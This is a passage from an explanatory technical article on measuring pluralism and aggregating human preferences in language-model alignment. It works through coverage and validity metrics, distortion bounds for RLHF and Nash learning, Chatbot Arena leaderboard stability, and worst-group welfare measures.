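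The squared differences between the two sets of ranks sum to 62, so the rank correlation across the eight models is 1 − (6 × 62)/(8 × 63), or about 0.26. It is this low mostly because of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and the judge ranked first. Without Claude, the correlation is 0.68. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer who relied on the judge to pick the most pluralistic of them would have chosen one of the two that people rated lowest.

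Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the judge overrated Claude, and they recommend using the judge to draw up a shortlist that people then evaluate. If a developer kept the judge's top four models, three of them would be in the human top four, whereas a random choice of four would include two on average.

The judge also scored three newer models that people hadn't rated. Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of all 11 models. An error as large as the one for Claude, about 0.10, could move Gemini 3 Pro from last place to sixth.

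### Do people hold the views that a response presents?

A model can raise its coverage by listing more and more positions, whether or not anyone holds them. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of the presented views that people actually support:

coverage = views both presented and held / all views held

validity = views both presented and held / all views presented

Suppose Model R added the case for no ban to its replies, along with three positions that none of the 100 people hold, such as requiring every pupil to bring a phone. Its coverage would rise from 2/3 to 1, but its validity would fall from 1 to 3/6, or 0.5. Validity isn't enough on its own either. Model P presents only one view, but its validity is 1 because some of the people hold that view.

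OvertonBench measures only coverage. Participants rate how well a response represents their own view, so including views that nobody holds doesn't lower the response's score unless the extra material annoys participants. A developer who trained a model to increase its coverage would need another way to check what the model adds.

Validity is hard to measure when the reference population is small. In a random group of 60 people, there is about a 30% chance that nobody holds a view held by 2% of the population. A response that included the view would then score lower on validity because the sample missed it. Researchers also have to decide when two statements express the same view. If a response makes one argument in three ways, counting it three times distorts the score.

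Language models may not be good at counting viewpoints. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tested them on Reddit discussions combined with arguments from Kialo, a website that organizes debates into arguments for and against a claim. The models tended to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints. They also misread arguments that concede a point to the other side before disagreeing. An automated measure of validity could make both errors.

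### Viewpoints from online discussions

In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) measure both coverage and validity, which they call recall and precision. Their method, PluralEval, takes its viewpoints from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conduct. It breaks the comments into single opinions, groups similar ones and summarizes each group. An LLM judge then decides which of these viewpoints a model's response expresses.

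In the main test, the researchers asked a model to list a set number of opinions people might have about a situation. This tests whether a model can produce a range of views on request, whereas OvertonBench tests whether a response to the question itself makes people feel represented.

Their main finding is that the models covered fewer viewpoints when the user revealed a belief, and left out more of the views that contradicted it. In a related test on threads about personal conduct, GPT-4.1 had to identify which of two viewpoints had received more votes from Reddit users. Its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a user's belief. OvertonBench's questions don't include the user's opinion, so its scores may overstate how many views a model presents to people who state theirs.

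According to the paper's published peer reviews, Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of the LLM judge's decisions, and the judge agreed with them 80% of the time. Most of its errors were false matches, such as accepting an opinion on the same topic that made a subtly different point. The researchers argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models, because the judge is equally lenient with all of them. But a lenient judge may favor models that give vague responses, since a vague response is more likely to resemble a viewpoint it doesn't express.

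One reviewer also asked for evidence that people see higher-scoring responses as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that this would be difficult to test, because a person would have to know all the viewpoints in a discussion to judge how many a response covered. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking people only about their own view. PluralEval draws on far more opinions, but they come from Reddit users, who are disproportionately male.

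### Coverage across many responses

Some studies measure coverage across many responses instead of one. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) compared human and model-written reviews of 100 books. For each book, they grouped the sentences from 1,000 human reviews into "aspects", such as disappointment with the ending. They then grouped whole reviews into five "perspectives" by the combination of aspects in each. An aspect or perspective counted as covered if it appeared at least once in the models' reviews.

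A Gemini 2.5 model that wrote each review as a different invented person covered 98% of the aspects but only 34% of the perspectives. A separate set of human reviews covered 98% of the perspectives. The model mentioned nearly everything that people mention, but it combined those points in far fewer ways. With the same invented people, GPT-4.1 mini covered fewer aspects (66%) but more perspectives (50%) than Gemini.

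Majer and colleagues treat their aspect measure as a test of Overton pluralism, but Overton pluralism is a property of a single response. Over 100 replies, Model Q would almost certainly argue for each of the three phone policies at least once and get full coverage. Coverage across many replies measures the range of views a model can produce, which may be wider than the range any one person receives.

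Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked models for solutions to climate change, sorted the answers into 48 topics, and compared post-trained models with versions that had no post-training. This shows which topics become more or less common during post-training. It uses no human opinions, which avoids the cost of recruiting people. Peter and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether the topics are valid, because the standard is another model.

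Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, compare individual responses, so they don't need to define viewpoints. They convert each human and model response into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. A human response counts as covered if at least one model response lies within a set distance of it. A second measure, similar to validity, is the share of model responses that lie within that distance of a human response.

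The study tested five small open models on three creative tasks: listing uses for a rope, naming ten unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. To show what score people would get, it repeated the calculation with a second group of human responses in place of the models' responses.

| | Coverage: models | Coverage: people | Within the human range: models | Within the human range: people |
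|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated words | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Fan fiction | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The models' responses fell within the human range more often than other people's did, but covered at most about half as much of that range. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average coverage on the rope task from 0.21 to 0.50 but lowered validity, the share of responses within the human range, from 0.97 to 0.92.

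These figures describe creative variety, and a match can be loose. Human annotators and LLM judges checked pairs of passages that counted as matches, and found clearly similar events in only 32% of the fan fiction pairs and clearly similar uses in 77% of the pairs about uses of a rope. The fan fiction comparison is also uneven, because the models wrote complete short stories while people wrote their texts for a fan community and not in response to the same prompt.

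The human comparison is still useful because it shows that even a second group of people doesn't reach full coverage. OvertonBench has no such comparison, because the researchers didn't ask people to write responses aimed at its maximum score of 1.0, which requires every cluster to give one response an average rating of at least 4. The models' scores of about 0.4 may therefore be far below what a careful human writer could achieve, or fairly close to it.

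## What do average ratings and win rates hide?

Most chatbot evaluations ask people to rate a response, or to say which of two responses is better, and then average the answers. They don't check which views a response covers. In the school-phone example, ratings and pairwise choices produce different winners.

Model P gets a 5 from 60 people and a 1 from the other 40, for a mean rating of 3.4. Model R gets a 4 from 90 people and a 2 from the other 10, for a mean of 3.8. Model Q averages 3.4 when it argues for the full ban, 2.2 for the lessons-only ban and 1.4 for no ban, for an overall mean of 2.84. If people instead vote for whichever of two replies they would rate higher, P beats R by 60 to 40.

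| | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 2.84 | 3.80 |
| Mean rating, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Win rate against P | – | 43% | 40% |
| Win rate against Q | 57% | – | 54% |
| Win rate against R | 60% | 46% | – |

With ties counted as half a win, P wins both of its contests, so a developer who relied on votes would release it. But P scores 0.6 on the rescaled ratings, and another option scores 0.7.

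### Order without strength

P wins because votes don't record how much people care, which is also why training steered the college-application chatbot away from the Pell Grant. The 60 people who want a full ban each lose one rating point if they get R instead of P, and the 30 who want a lessons-only ban each lose three points if they get P instead of R, but everyone has one vote.

If the 60 had rated R at 2 instead of 4, R's mean would be 2.6 and P would have the higher mean, but the vote would still be 60 to 40.

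Ratings do record how much people like a reply, but averaging them assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone. Two people who like a reply equally may give it a 3 and a 5. People can also sway the average by exaggerating. If the 60 gave R a 1 to make sure P won, R's mean would fall to 2.0. In a comparison, each person gets only one vote, which is a reason to prefer comparisons despite what they leave out. A mean also hides how ratings are spread. A model that everyone rated 3.4 would tie with P, even though 40 people gave P the lowest possible score.

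### How much can comparisons lose?

Real choices are less predictable than those in the example, and how much they vary gives some information about how strong a preference is. People often pick a response they like slightly less, but rarely one they like much less. If researchers could give one person the same comparison many times, they could estimate the strength of that person's preference from how often the choice changed. In practice, they usually have one choice from each of many people.

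Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average benefit this can cost. In their model, each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response, and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model when choosing between responses x and y:

chance of choosing x = 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

Here u is the user's utility, and β measures how reliably people choose the response they prefer. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF, which has the same symbol. If people choose their least preferred response over their favourite 1% of the time, β is the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.60.

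The distortion of a training method is the largest ratio, across all possible populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method delivers with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best option. Choosing P over R gives a ratio of 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, but another population could give a larger one.

Some loss is unavoidable because the curve that turns utility differences into choices flattens. Take 1,000 users with β at 4.60. For 187 of them, response A has a utility of 1 and every other response has a utility of 0. For the remaining 813, A has a utility of 0 and every other response has a utility of 0.1. The 187 choose A 99% of the time, giving it about 185 votes. The 813 have such a weak preference that they still choose A 39% of the time, adding about 315. A therefore gets half the votes against every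 alternative, and the alternatives split evenly among themselves.

A's average utility is 0.187 and every other response's is 0.081, so A is 2.3 times as good. But all the votes are tied, and no method could identify A from one comparison per user, no matter how many users it had. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves each person's choice probability only about four times as far from 50%. If that probability moved in proportion to the strength of the preference, vote totals would identify the response with the highest average utility.

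As the majority's preference gets weaker and the number of responses grows, the unavoidable loss approaches

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

At a β of 4.60 this is 2.34, so even the best possible method can guarantee only about 43% of the best achievable average utility. For large β, the value is close to β/2. The worst case gets worse as people choose more reliably, because their choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are. In the limiting case, the school-phone vote, people always pick the reply they prefer.

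### Two ways to train on the same votes

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this best possible guarantee. It uses the win rates between pairs of responses instead of giving each response a score. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a mix of responses and try to win the larger share of votes. The trained model plays the equilibrium strategy, a mix that no other mix beats on average.

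The proof takes only a few lines. Because no rival beats the Nash model, it wins at least half the votes against the model with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that a win rate can exceed one half by at most

β × (L × winner's average utility − ℓ × loser's average utility)

where L is 1/4, the slope of the choice curve at its steepest point, and ℓ is the curve's average slope as the utility difference goes from 0 to 1. With the Nash model as winner and the best model as loser, this quantity can't be negative. The best model's average utility is therefore at most L/ℓ times the Nash model's, and L/ℓ equals the expression above.

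Standard preference training, including RLHF and direct preference optimization, has weaker guarantees. The results depend on whether training limits how far the model can drift from its starting point.

| | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Standard preference training | At least about β, at most about β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no bound |

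These approximations hold for large β. When β is 4.60, the exact upper limit for standard training without a drift limit is 5.5, the square of 2.34.

The exponential case arises when annotators mostly compare responses with something the model can't produce. Suppose nearly every comparison includes response Z, which 95% of users love (a utility of 1) but the starting model almost never writes. Those users give X a utility of 0.22 and Y a utility of 0. The other 5% give Y a utility of 1 and both X and Z a utility of 0. With β at 4.60, X beats Z about 5% of the time, and Y beats Z about 6% of the time because the 5% strongly prefer it. Standard training therefore scores Y above X. The drift limit rules out Z, so the model learns to write Y, even though 70% of users would choose X over Y and X's average utility is about four times as high. Nash learning also uses the direct comparison between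 X and Y.

With β at 10 and a suitably smaller minority, the same construction produces a roughly 600-fold loss. At that β, people would choose their least preferred response over their favourite about once in 22,000 comparisons. The unbounded case needs no particular β, but the two responses in a comparison must not be drawn independently.

Nash learning has the better guarantee, but it doesn't recover the strength of preferences either. In the school-phone example, P beats both other models, so the equilibrium strategy is always to use P. Nash learning would therefore give the same 0.6 as a simple vote.

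### Are typical losses that large?

Gölz and colleagues designed their populations to produce the largest possible losses, and they don't estimate how often real populations resemble these. They also assume that everyone has the same β, that people's utilities are on a common scale, and that all unpredictability comes from weak preferences. But an annotator who clicks carelessly is equally unpredictable whether the stakes are high or low, so we can't infer the strength of their preferences from that kind of noise. They analyze each prompt separately, although real reward models generalize across prompts.

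The exponential result also depends on a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the starting model writes. Developers often have annotators compare the model's own responses, which removes the mismatch. In that case, Gölz and colleagues know that the distortion of standard training can still reach about β, but they don't know how much higher it can go.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the response that wins a majority of votes also has the higher average utility. The school-phone example doesn't meet this condition. When we move from R to P, 60 people gain one point each, 30 lose three points each and ten lose one point each, so the large differences are all on one side. Symmetry is more plausible for a matter of degree, such as how long an answer should be, than for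 a feature that matters a lot to a few people and hardly at all to everyone else.

Standard training can rank responses in the wrong order even when preferences are symmetric. Aouad and colleagues show, for a simplified model with normally distributed data, that fitting a single set of scores weights people by how unpredictable their choices are, so those who firmly favour one side count for less than those who waver. Their alternative method judges scores only by whether they rank each pair the same way the votes do. In a test on simulated people calibrated to real ones, standard training disagreed with the true average preference on 12% of pairs, and the alternative on 8%. Neither method could account for a minority's strong preferences in a lopsided population, because even the alternative follows the majority on each pair.

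Real ratings also suggest losses much smaller than the extreme examples. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person for training, and used separate ratings to measure how satisfied people were with the result. For the group that Nash learning served worst, the best single choice would have been 1.28 times as good on average. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced the ratio to 1.08. A chatbot's losses could be larger because it has far more than four possible answers, but it can also adapt to individual users in ways that these comparisons don't account for.

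### Who is missing from the top of a leaderboard?

Chatbot Arena, a public website run by the company LMArena, ranks finished models using the same calculation as standard preference training. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the models by score. Gölz and colleagues' results therefore apply here too, so in the worst case the top-ranked model could give users about β times less average utility than another model on the list. The ranking can also depend on which pairs the site shows most often, even without problems such as companies privately testing models before release.

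Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, describe a different failure, which would remain even if the votes measured every pair perfectly. They give two invented populations that rank six models, A to F. In the first population, 60% of people rank them in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. The second population has ten groups of 10% each, with these rankings:

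ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB

In both populations, whichever model comes earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes in every pairing, so both leaderboards rank the models A, B, C, D, E, F. In the second population, the top three models always include each person's favourite. In the first, they are the three models that 40% of people like least. Replacing C with F in the top three would give everyone in the first population their favourite, but in the second, F is everybody's fourth choice.

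The populations differ only in how each person's choices go together. A site that collects one vote per visitor can't tell them apart.

Haghtalab and colleagues' remedy is local stability, a property from research on electing committees. A list of k models is locally stable if no model left off it is preferred to everything on it by more than 1/k of users. To measure how far a list falls short, the researchers use a stability ratio:

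stability ratio = k × largest share of users who prefer one omitted model to the whole list

A ratio of 1 or less means the list is stable. In the first population, 40% prefer F to all of A, B and C, so the ratio is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and the list is unstable. In the second population, the ratio is 0. A full leaderboard has to pass the test at every length, so its top two, top three and top four must each be stable.

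Local stability doesn't require anyone to define the groups in advance or collect demographic data. A group counts if its members all prefer the same omitted model to everything on the list. But local stability doesn't protect small groups when the list is short. If 10% of users shared a favourite model and disliked all the others, a top-five list could leave it out and still have a ratio of only 0.5.

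To build a stable list, the researchers adapted an earlier algorithm that needed each user's complete ranking. Their version works from a limited number of comparisons per user:

1. It finds a lottery over short lists that is approximately stable for the users not yet satisfied.
2. From the lists in the lottery, it picks the one that leaves the fewest of those users unsatisfied. Roughly speaking, users count as satisfied if their favourite on the chosen list is at least as good, in their view, as their favourite on a quarter of the lists the lottery might have drawn.
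3. It adds the chosen models to the final list, sets aside the satisfied users and repeats the process for the others with a list about half as long.

Each round starts with the people who didn't get a model they like in earlier rounds, so a large minority eventually gets one. The number of comparisons each user has to make grows roughly in proportion to k.

The proved guarantee is weak for lists of a practical length. It limits the stability ratio to about 16, which means that for a list of k models, at most about 16/k of users prefer any one omitted model to every model on the list. That limit is 100% or more when k is 16 or less, so it guarantees nothing for lists that short. The best proved limit for a full ranking is four times as high. The case for using the method therefore depends on how it performs in tests.

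The main test used simulated users based on LMArena data. Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 highest-ranked models and the 20 largest prompt categories from about 140,000 votes. They ranked the models within each category, then simulated users whose preferences varied around one of these rankings. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley–Terry leaderboard failed the stability test for the top four and top five. With more variation it failed only for the top five, and with the most variation it passed at every length, because no large group wanted the same omitted model. The new rankings passed in every case. This included rankings from a simpler version of the algorithm, which adds one model at a time and has no strong guarantee.

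These groups represent different kinds of task, such as coding or writing, so the test doesn't show that the top places exclude the preferences of any group of actual LMArena visitors. The researchers also couldn't run their algorithm on the existing votes, because it has to choose which models each user compares next. They assume each person has one fixed ranking, but the same visitor may prefer one model for poetry and another for tax questions.

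### When the models are similar

Giving each model one score also fixes how often any model should beat any other. If A's odds of beating B are 2 to 1 and B's odds of beating C are 3 to 1, A's odds of beating C must be 6 to 1. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, covering 129 models.

The rule failed for related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against the same opponents predicted a win rate of 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues estimated a multiplier on the predicted log-odds for each type of relationship, with pairs of unrelated models as the baseline. It was 1.37 for different versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 turns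 a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025, on newer models, gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, in the same order.

One explanation is that when two answers are nearly identical, people compare the few details that differ and mostly agree if one answer is better on them, while a choice between very different answers depends more on taste. Votes also ended in ties more often for related models (43–44%) than for unrelated ones (35%), so people tended to call near-copies either equal or clearly different.

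Another possible cause is disagreement among voters. If some people like a company's house style and others dislike it, their votes will split when its models face another company's, which moves those win rates closer to 50%. The style can't split the vote between two models that share it. Bakshi and colleagues can't separate these explanations with Arena data.

A win rate doesn't measure how much better a model is. If a company's new model beats a nearly identical older version 65% of the time, voters may be agreeing about a small improvement. The same win rate against an unrelated model would suggest a larger gap in overall appeal.

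The leaderboard's order hardly changes after a correction for similarity. The corrected and original scores had a rank correlation of 0.9999, mainly because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. The error matters more when someone uses the scores to predict the win rate between two related models. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 direct votes would measure that win rate to within three percentage points, whereas votes against other models would leave the estimate about 2.5 points off, however many were collected.

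Single scores also rest on a stronger assumption, Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. In the textbook counterexample, commuters choose between a car and a red bus, and adding an identical blue bus takes passengers from the red bus but not from the car. Arena votes can't be used to test this assumption because visitors see only two answers at a time.

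Bakshi and colleagues tested the axiom with four LLM judges, who chose among three answers to each of 200 prompts. When the third answer came from a close relative of one of the other two models, it took votes mostly from that model. Compared with adding an unrelated model, adding the relative raised the odds of judges choosing the other original model over the related one by only about 10%. Within individual prompts the increase was about 3%, which is compatible with no effect. In human ratings from PRISM, the pattern was clear only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1. The evidence that single scores fail is therefore much stronger for head-to-head comparisons of related models than for choices among three or more.

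### How does one person's participation affect the others?

An average also hides whose preferences influenced it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures this with the participation externality, which is the change in one person's welfare when another person's data is included in training rather than left out.

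Model Q, for example, draws positions in proportion to how many people hold them. If one of the ten people who want no ban dropped out, Q would draw the full-ban position 60/99 of the time instead of 60/100. Each full-ban supporter's average rating would rise by 0.024, each lessons-only supporter's would rise by 0.012, and each of the nine remaining opponents' would fall by 0.036. That person's participation lowers the other 99 people's ratings by about 1.5 points in total, even though the person has done nothing wrong. Under a rule like this, anyone with an unpopular view tends to have a negative effect on the rest, so a developer who removed annotators with negative externalities would be removing minorities.

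To estimate the effects in real data, Wojtowicz and colleagues used the 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset who had made at least 20 choices. They placed each response on 15 dimensions and estimated each annotator's preferences over those dimensions separately. They then calculated each person's welfare under several rules for combining the preferences. Welfare is zero if a rule serves the person only as well as a random choice between the two responses, and negative if it serves them worse.

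- **The utilitarian rule** maximizes average welfare.
- **Standard preference training** pools everyone's choices without recording who made them.
- **Random dictatorship** picks an annotator at random for each request and follows that person's preference.
- **Harm-bounded rules** maximize average welfare but don't let anyone's welfare fall below a set floor.

Some annotators had negative welfare under each of the first three rules, including the one that maximizes the average. The floors protected them but lowered average welfare. This loss came from the few annotators who would otherwise have fallen below the floor. Including any one of them moved the model away from what suited most of the others, so they accounted for nearly all the externalities.

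Random dictatorship resembles Model Q, which has the lowest mean rating of the three models. On Community Alignment, random dictatorship achieved 26.0% less welfare than the utilitarian rule. The study also covered kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems. Across its four datasets, the welfare loss ranged from 15.7% to 41.8% and was larger where people were more evenly divided.

This loss also bears on standard training. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model trained on pooled choices gives each person the same average welfare as answering each request with a randomly chosen annotator's choice. This is random dictatorship if annotators always choose what they prefer and all contribute equally to every comparison. The result applies only to a model that reproduces the annotators' split, so it doesn't cover one whose training has amplified the majority.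 The 26.0% figure isn't directly comparable with distortion, because its baseline is the welfare from a random choice, while distortion's is zero utility.

The individual estimates are too noisy to support conclusions about particular people. When the researchers split each annotator's choices into two random halves and calculated the externalities from each half, the two sets of results correlated at only 0.39. In the kidney data, where each person made about 480 choices instead of about 57, the correlation was 0.90. Errors in the fitted preferences would also make annotators look more different than they are, so the estimated number harmed may be too high.

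## How well does the model serve the people it serves worst?

Wojtowicz and colleagues' harm-bounded rules set a minimum for each person's welfare. Evaluators can apply a similar idea to a finished model by scoring it on how well it serves the people it serves worst.

### From group averages to a score

Researchers start with each group's mean rating of the model. They can then summarize dissatisfaction in several ways:

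- *Worst-group satisfaction* is the lowest of the group means.
- *The gap between groups* is the highest group mean minus the lowest.
- *The share below a threshold* is the percentage of ratings that fall short of a chosen level, such as 3 out of 5.
- *The tail average* is the mean satisfaction of the worst-served 10% of people, whichever groups they belong to.

In the school-phone example, the groups are the holders of the three positions.

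| | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean from the 60 (full ban) | 5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Mean from the 30 (lessons only) | 1 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Mean from the 10 (no ban) | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Worst-group satisfaction | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Gap between groups | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ratings below 3 | 40% | 54% | 10% |

Opponents of a ban see their own position in one in ten of Q's replies, so their mean satisfaction is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. That puts Q ahead of P on worst-group satisfaction, although Q's replies disappoint people more often. P's replies disappoint the same 40 people every time, but the people disappointed by Q's vary from reply to reply. The results also depend on the threshold for counting someone as satisfied. If only a 5 counted, R would satisfy nobody and P would satisfy 60 people.

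An overall average can hide how poorly a model serves some groups, especially when other groups supply more of the data. *MixDPO*, a 2026 paper on preference strength, found that aggregate metrics can mask differences between subgroups because they weight frequent comparisons disproportionately.

The lowest measured group average tends to understate how well a model serves its worst-served group, because chance variation pulls some averages down. Suppose a model's true average rating is 3.8 in each of 20 groups, 25 people from each group rate it, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2. The lowest of the 20 measured averages will typically be about 3.35, so the model will seem to serve one group worse even though it serves them all equally well. Researchers can avoid this by using half the ratings to find the worst-served group and the other half to score it.

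### Levelling down

Suppose a fourth model, S, gives vague replies that every group rates 2.1 on average. S scores higher than R on worst-group satisfaction (2.1 versus 2), but its mean rating is lower (2.1 versus 3.8). Switching from R to S would lower the average rating among 90 people by 1.9 points and raise it among the other ten by 0.1 points.

It is even easier to score well on the gap between groups, because a model that everyone rates 1 has a perfect gap of zero. The gap improves when the better-off lose and nobody gains, which philosophers call levelling down. Worst-group satisfaction doesn't change in that case. If R's 90 satisfied users dropped from 4 to 2, for example, R's worst-group score would stay the same.

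The simplest remedy is to report the mean alongside the minimum. R has a mean of 3.8 and a minimum of 2, Q has 2.84 and 1.4, and P has 3.4 and 1. R beats P and Q on both figures, so a view about how much the worst-off should count is needed only to choose between R and S.

A developer who needs a single number can use a welfare function that gives extra weight to people with low satisfaction. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, take one from economics:

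welfare = average over people of u^ρ/ρ (or of log u when ρ = 0)

Here u is a person's satisfaction, and ρ sets how much inequality matters. At ρ = 1, the function ranks models by mean satisfaction. As ρ falls, gains for badly served people count for more. At ρ = 0, a small gain for someone whose satisfaction is 2 counts twice as much as the same gain for someone whose satisfaction is 4, and at ρ = −5 it counts 64 times as much. As ρ falls without limit, the ranking approaches a ranking by the satisfaction of the worst-served person.

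The results are easier to read as an equivalent rating, which is the rating that would produce the same welfare if everyone gave it. For any ρ other than 0, this is the average of u^ρ, raised to the power 1/ρ. Using each group's mean as its members' satisfaction gives:

| | Model P | Model Q | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 (mean) | 3.40 | 2.84 | 3.80 | 2.10 |
| ρ = 0 | 2.63 | 2.73 | 3.73 | 2.10 |
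| ρ = −5 | 1.20 | 2.08 | 3.02 | 2.10 |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 2.10 |

Q overtakes P by ρ = 0, but S overtakes R only when ρ falls below about −47. A developer can therefore give the worst-off high priority without preferring S to R.

The choice of ρ is still a value judgment, and the result also depends on where the rating scale starts. If ratings ran from 0 to 4, everyone who gave P the lowest rating would have a satisfaction of zero, and P would then get the worst possible score for any ρ of zero or below. Ding and colleagues add a constant to everyone's satisfaction to prevent this.

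### Who chooses the model, and who gains?

PRISM can show how one group's choice affects another group. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the online platform Prolific in late 2023. Participants first completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a language model. They mostly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, rating each between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, which they rated 54 on average.

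Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to talk to the models. The researchers asked each of them to have six conversations: two on any subject, two connected with their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

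The participants included samples of about 300 people each from the United States and the United Kingdom, roughly matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The dataset as a whole leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone wrote in English. The researchers told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, so the ratings are weak evidence of how people would judge longer ones.

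PRISM's model rankings are now out of date, since the 21 models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. The rankings depended heavily on who rated the models. PaLM 2 fell four places when only US participants' ratings were counted, one of the Llama models fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven among those from Africa. Some of this movement is probably noise, because only 60 participants came from Asia and even random samples of 100 people were too small to clearly separate the top ten models.

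In their welfare experiment, Kirk and colleagues asked what happens when a few people choose a model that everyone then has to use. Ideally they would have trained a separate model on each group's feedback. As a cheaper approximation, they let groups choose among the 21 existing models:

1. They drew a random sample of people from the US participants. Four versions drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the full representative sample, and three drew 100 people who were all male, all white or all aged 45 and over.
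2. The sample "chose" the model with the highest average rating among its members.
3. The researchers calculated that model's average rating among all the US participants, and separately among those who were not male, not white, or under 45.
4. They repeated the draw many times to see how good or bad the results tended to be.

Larger representative samples chose better models. Samples of 100 men chose models that were worse for the population as a whole than those chosen by representative samples of 100. Samples of 100 white people chose models that were better for the population as a whole than those chosen by representative samples, but worse for non-white participants, so a developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white samples and missed this harm. The all-white samples may have done well on average partly because white people made up most of the population,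 and people who agree with one another identify the majority's favourite more reliably.

The results were similar for the UK. They were also similar when the researchers counted how often people chose a model instead of averaging ratings, which avoids differences in how people use rating scales. But the groups were small and may have differed in ways that the census matching didn't cover. They also talked about different things, so a group may have chosen a model that was good at its own topics. The people who chose the model also belonged to the population that judged it, which gives representative samples an advantage among non-white participants, because some of those participants helped choose the model.

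In the experiment's US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice when it appeared with up to three others. Four equally good models would each have had a 25% chance. The top model's chance of beating all 20 rivals at once can only be lower. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. But the 45% reflects variation between prompts as well as disagreement between people, since a model can answer one question best and the next poorly.

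### Training for the worst-off group

Developers can also use the worst-group score as a training target. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that a single reward model leaves a gap between what a group gets and what would suit it best. The smallest possible gap grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. Their alternative trains a separate reward model for each group and then looks after whichever group is worst off:

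1. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes that annotator's recorded choices most probable.
2. It retrains each reward model on the choices of its own annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups settle.
3. It estimates the average reward that each group gets from the current language model and finds the lowest.
4. It adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and then returns to step 3.

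In the school-phone example, suppose a model can argue for any one position or give R's two-sided reply. If we ignore the drift penalty, it does best for its worst-off group by giving R's reply two-thirds of the time and arguing for no ban the rest of the time. Every group then rates it 3 on average. Compared with always using R's reply, ten people gain a point each and the other 90 lose a point each. This target in effect gives those ten people as much weight as the other 90 combined.

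In their first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-2 write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews, and the other 20% preferred short ones. Standard training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two groups' preferences were compatible, so this test was easier than one where any answer that pleases one group displeases another.

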